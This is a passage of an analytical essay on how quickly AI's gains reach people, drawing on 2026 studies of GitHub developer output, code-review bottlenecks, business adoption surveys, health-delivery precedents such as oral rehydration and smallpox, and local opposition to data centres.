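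This delivery failure is partly a lack of knowledge that laboratory research doesn't supply. AI could help by telling parents to ask for ORS. If that advice reached half of the parents who don't now ask, and half of those followed it, prescribing would rise by about 6 points (a quarter of 24.5), from 42% to about 48%. A radio announcement might have the same effect. Neither would help a family that sees no provider. Nearly half of the under-prescribing also has no known cause.

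### Reaching the poorest countries

Amodei guesses that perhaps 50% of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He expects AI to plan disease campaigns and organise supplies better than people do, but he names corruption, weak institutions and suspicion of treatments as obstacles. By comparison, oral rehydration solution (ORS) reaches slightly more than half of the world's diarrhoea cases after more than 50 years.

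Smallpox is a better precedent for his argument. The World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The vaccine was already about 170 years old in 1967, so a lack of organisation, money and a heat-stable version had delayed eradication. Vaccinators could seek people out, and one successful vaccination protected a person for years. Oral rehydration solution (ORS), by contrast, depends on a parent and usually a provider making the right decision each time a child falls ill.

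The campaign against Guinea worm, which Amodei also mentions, shows that such efforts can succeed without a vaccine or a cure. Health workers taught villagers to filter their drinking water and keep infected people out of ponds, and cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. The decline took nearly four decades because people had to change their habits village by village.

Amodei's guess is therefore most plausible for treatments that people need only once and that governments or charities can deliver in a campaign. Many of the advances on his list are much harder to deliver. A cancer treatment adapted to one patient's tumour requires an early diagnosis, a genetics laboratory and repeated hospital visits, and making the drug cheap does not provide a village with any of these.

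## Whether AI's gains have reached people so far

AI models have improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. AI has also become much cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on reasoning, maths and science tests has fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023.

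Better models help people only if they lead to better products, better services or higher incomes. Software is the best place to check whether this has happened, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work.

### From code to the apps people use

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a developer saves a set of changes as a "commit". Developers open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check some changes and add them to the project. A "release" is a numbered version that others can install.

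Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. These were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The economists compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For someone who uses all these tools, they estimate:

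| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by about 180% and releases by only 30%. Part of the difference comes from the method, because agents that work alone can't publish releases and so add nothing to that figure. Even without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

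Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

The results fit the weak-link model, in which the tasks left to people limit total output. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They also give the earlier stage a weight of 0.75 in each step. Suppose AI wrote unlimited code for nothing and people did everything else as before. With these values, output *n* stages later would rise by a factor of:

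(1 − 0.75^n)^(−1/3)

Releases come five stages after lines of code, so they would rise by only about 9%. But agents that work alongside developers have raised releases by 20%, so they must be helping with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from writing code towards checking and distributing it. Their model is very simple, and they fitted it only to autocomplete, but it shows why an AI that only wrote code faster would soon stop adding much.

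Some of AI's gains are also lost after software is released. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

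Demirer and colleagues go a little too far when they infer that the extra apps aren't matching people's needs any better either. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of new apps with some audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200 a month. Each would have fewer users on average, but some of those users might prefer the new app to their old one.

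The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so better software won't necessarily increase use. The app-store figures leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to older apps.

Other studies of shared code have mixed results. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which uses older data, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised output by only 3.6%. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds that commits rise briefly after a project adopts AI and then decline. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates that growth in downloads from npm and PyPI, two collections of code that programmers reuse, has sped up since coding agents arrived. But automated systems make many of those downloads, so download counts are a poor measure of how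 many people use the finished software.

### When reviewers can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens between writing code and releasing it at one mid-sized software firm. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

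The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To isolate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave increases of around 15%, neither statistically significant. The gain was about 12% in projects begun before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. Banks and governments may therefore benefit less, because many still run on old software.

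The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without comment. People did not get faster at careful checking, so the company let AI do more of it.

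This may have been a sensible choice. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. The extra output was also expensive, since monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Pull requests measure activity, so the study can't show how much customers gained.

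Software is probably one of the easier fields in which to loosen the bottleneck of human checking, because a software company can decide for itself how much checking to give up. A hospital or an aircraft maker often can't, because the law or its insurer requires a qualified person to sign off.

### Firms that use AI and firms that gain from it

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, but it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms answered yes to the broader question, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the old and new answers separately because they aren't comparable.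 In its chart, use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% in the surveys up to October 2026.

The bureau later changed the wording again, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the survey that ended on 1 November, the share of firms using AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small overall fall does not suggest that businesses are giving up on AI.

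Counting firms also understates how many people work for a firm that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. But a firm counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

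Small firms are more positive about AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey covered in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 93% of those using AI reported a positive effect, although only 18% had fully built it into their core operations. The firms had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are not typical. Their answers are also compatible with the executives' reports, because an owner who finishes the accounts an hour earlier has gained something even if the firm sells no more than before.

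The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year. That is about the size of Cowen's guess for economic growth. Firms have recently been good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. The benefits are harder to predict, and the same government research found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

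People can benefit from AI without any firm producing more. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would want for giving up chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than AI companies earn from them. If a free chatbot helps someone understand a letter from the hospital, that benefit hardly appears in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues say AI's measured contribution to output is still small compared with its abilities.

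### How to read the delay

Slow results could have several causes, each of which would produce a different pattern over time. If firms need time to learn and reorganise, the same AI model should become more useful the longer they have it. If today's models are too weak, output should jump when a better one arrives. If people are slowing down an essential step, better models should add little until AI can take over that step and the organisation allows it to.

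Software studies differ on whether developers gain more from AI as they practice using it. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, a coding agent, soon after its launch. Their gains rose sharply when a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, saw no such rise. The economists conclude that better models matter more than practice. But autocomplete is simple, so its users may have had little to learn.

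He and colleagues found that output grew as developers gained experience with AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of better models. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to matter as much as the real ones.

Experiments could settle this, but they have become harder to run. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) found that developers' choice of tasks distorted the results of a later study. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most, an experiment will understate AI's benefits.

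Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that technologies spread slowly fits the business surveys well. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed regularly used AI, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Most firms resemble the factories in Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity example that had bought electric motors but had not yet been rebuilt around them. If the theory is right, small gains in 2026 are normal and larger ones may take decades.

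Their critics doubt that AI must follow that timetable. The writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have adopted AI unusually fast, and that if AI did AI research, it could improve enormously before most firms had reorganised. Genewein and colleagues treat "normal technology" as one possibility among several. They argue that even if the best models stopped improving, falling prices would make the mental work AI can already do widely available. Any tasks that still needed people would then become bottlenecks, giving firms a stronger reason to automate them.

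Today's evidence is a strong reason not to predict economic growth from test scores or coding speed. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the AI he describes could also review the code, test the product and look for customers. It doesn't support his forecast either, since nobody has yet observed such a system at work. A better test would be whether releases and use start to grow as fast as commits once companies let AI handle those later stages.

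Even that test might give too hopeful a picture of other industries. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in software and mathematics. A program can run a thousand tests in a minute, but a school may need years to find out whether a new teaching method works.

### Opposition to data centres and to AI itself

Politics can also slow AI development. The largest models need data centres, and people living nearby may object to the noise, new power lines or higher electricity bills. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its grid.

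Data centres raise the same conflict as wind farms, since users everywhere benefit while a few neighbours bear much of the burden. But a company rejected by one county can apply to another, so 20 cancellations may not mean 20 fewer data centres. A statewide pause is harder for companies to get around, especially if other states also have long queues for grid connections.

Such delays matter most if AI starts to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating, even without more researchers or computing power, if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. The economists think the staff's figure is probably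 too high. They conclude that AI has not reached the threshold, though each point seems to raise productivity more than it used to.

They also warn that political and social barriers could stop such an acceleration even if it became technically possible. Better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful, so blocking data centres could hold back research that AI had otherwise automated. Slower releases would reduce the revenue that helps pay for new computers. They cite the Trump administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that governments may intervene, since the administration had previously left AI companies largely alone.

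Some delay could be worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues note that a sudden jump in AI's abilities would leave less time to build safeguards, and that laws and institutions might not keep up. Residents also have a fair complaint if their electricity bills pay for a grid connection that mainly serves a distant company.

Genewein and colleagues say that legal and regulatory limits will matter greatly, but they leave them out of their forecasts. They caution that even an AI more capable than a large organisation of people might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. They also estimate that better chips and algorithms alone could cut the cost of running a given AI task at least fourfold every year. A task that costs $1,000 today would then cost about $16 in three years, even if companies stopped increasing their investment in computing. This suggests that towns refusing data centres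 would do little to keep local firms from using today's AI, but enough refusals could delay the far more capable systems on which Amodei's hopes depend.
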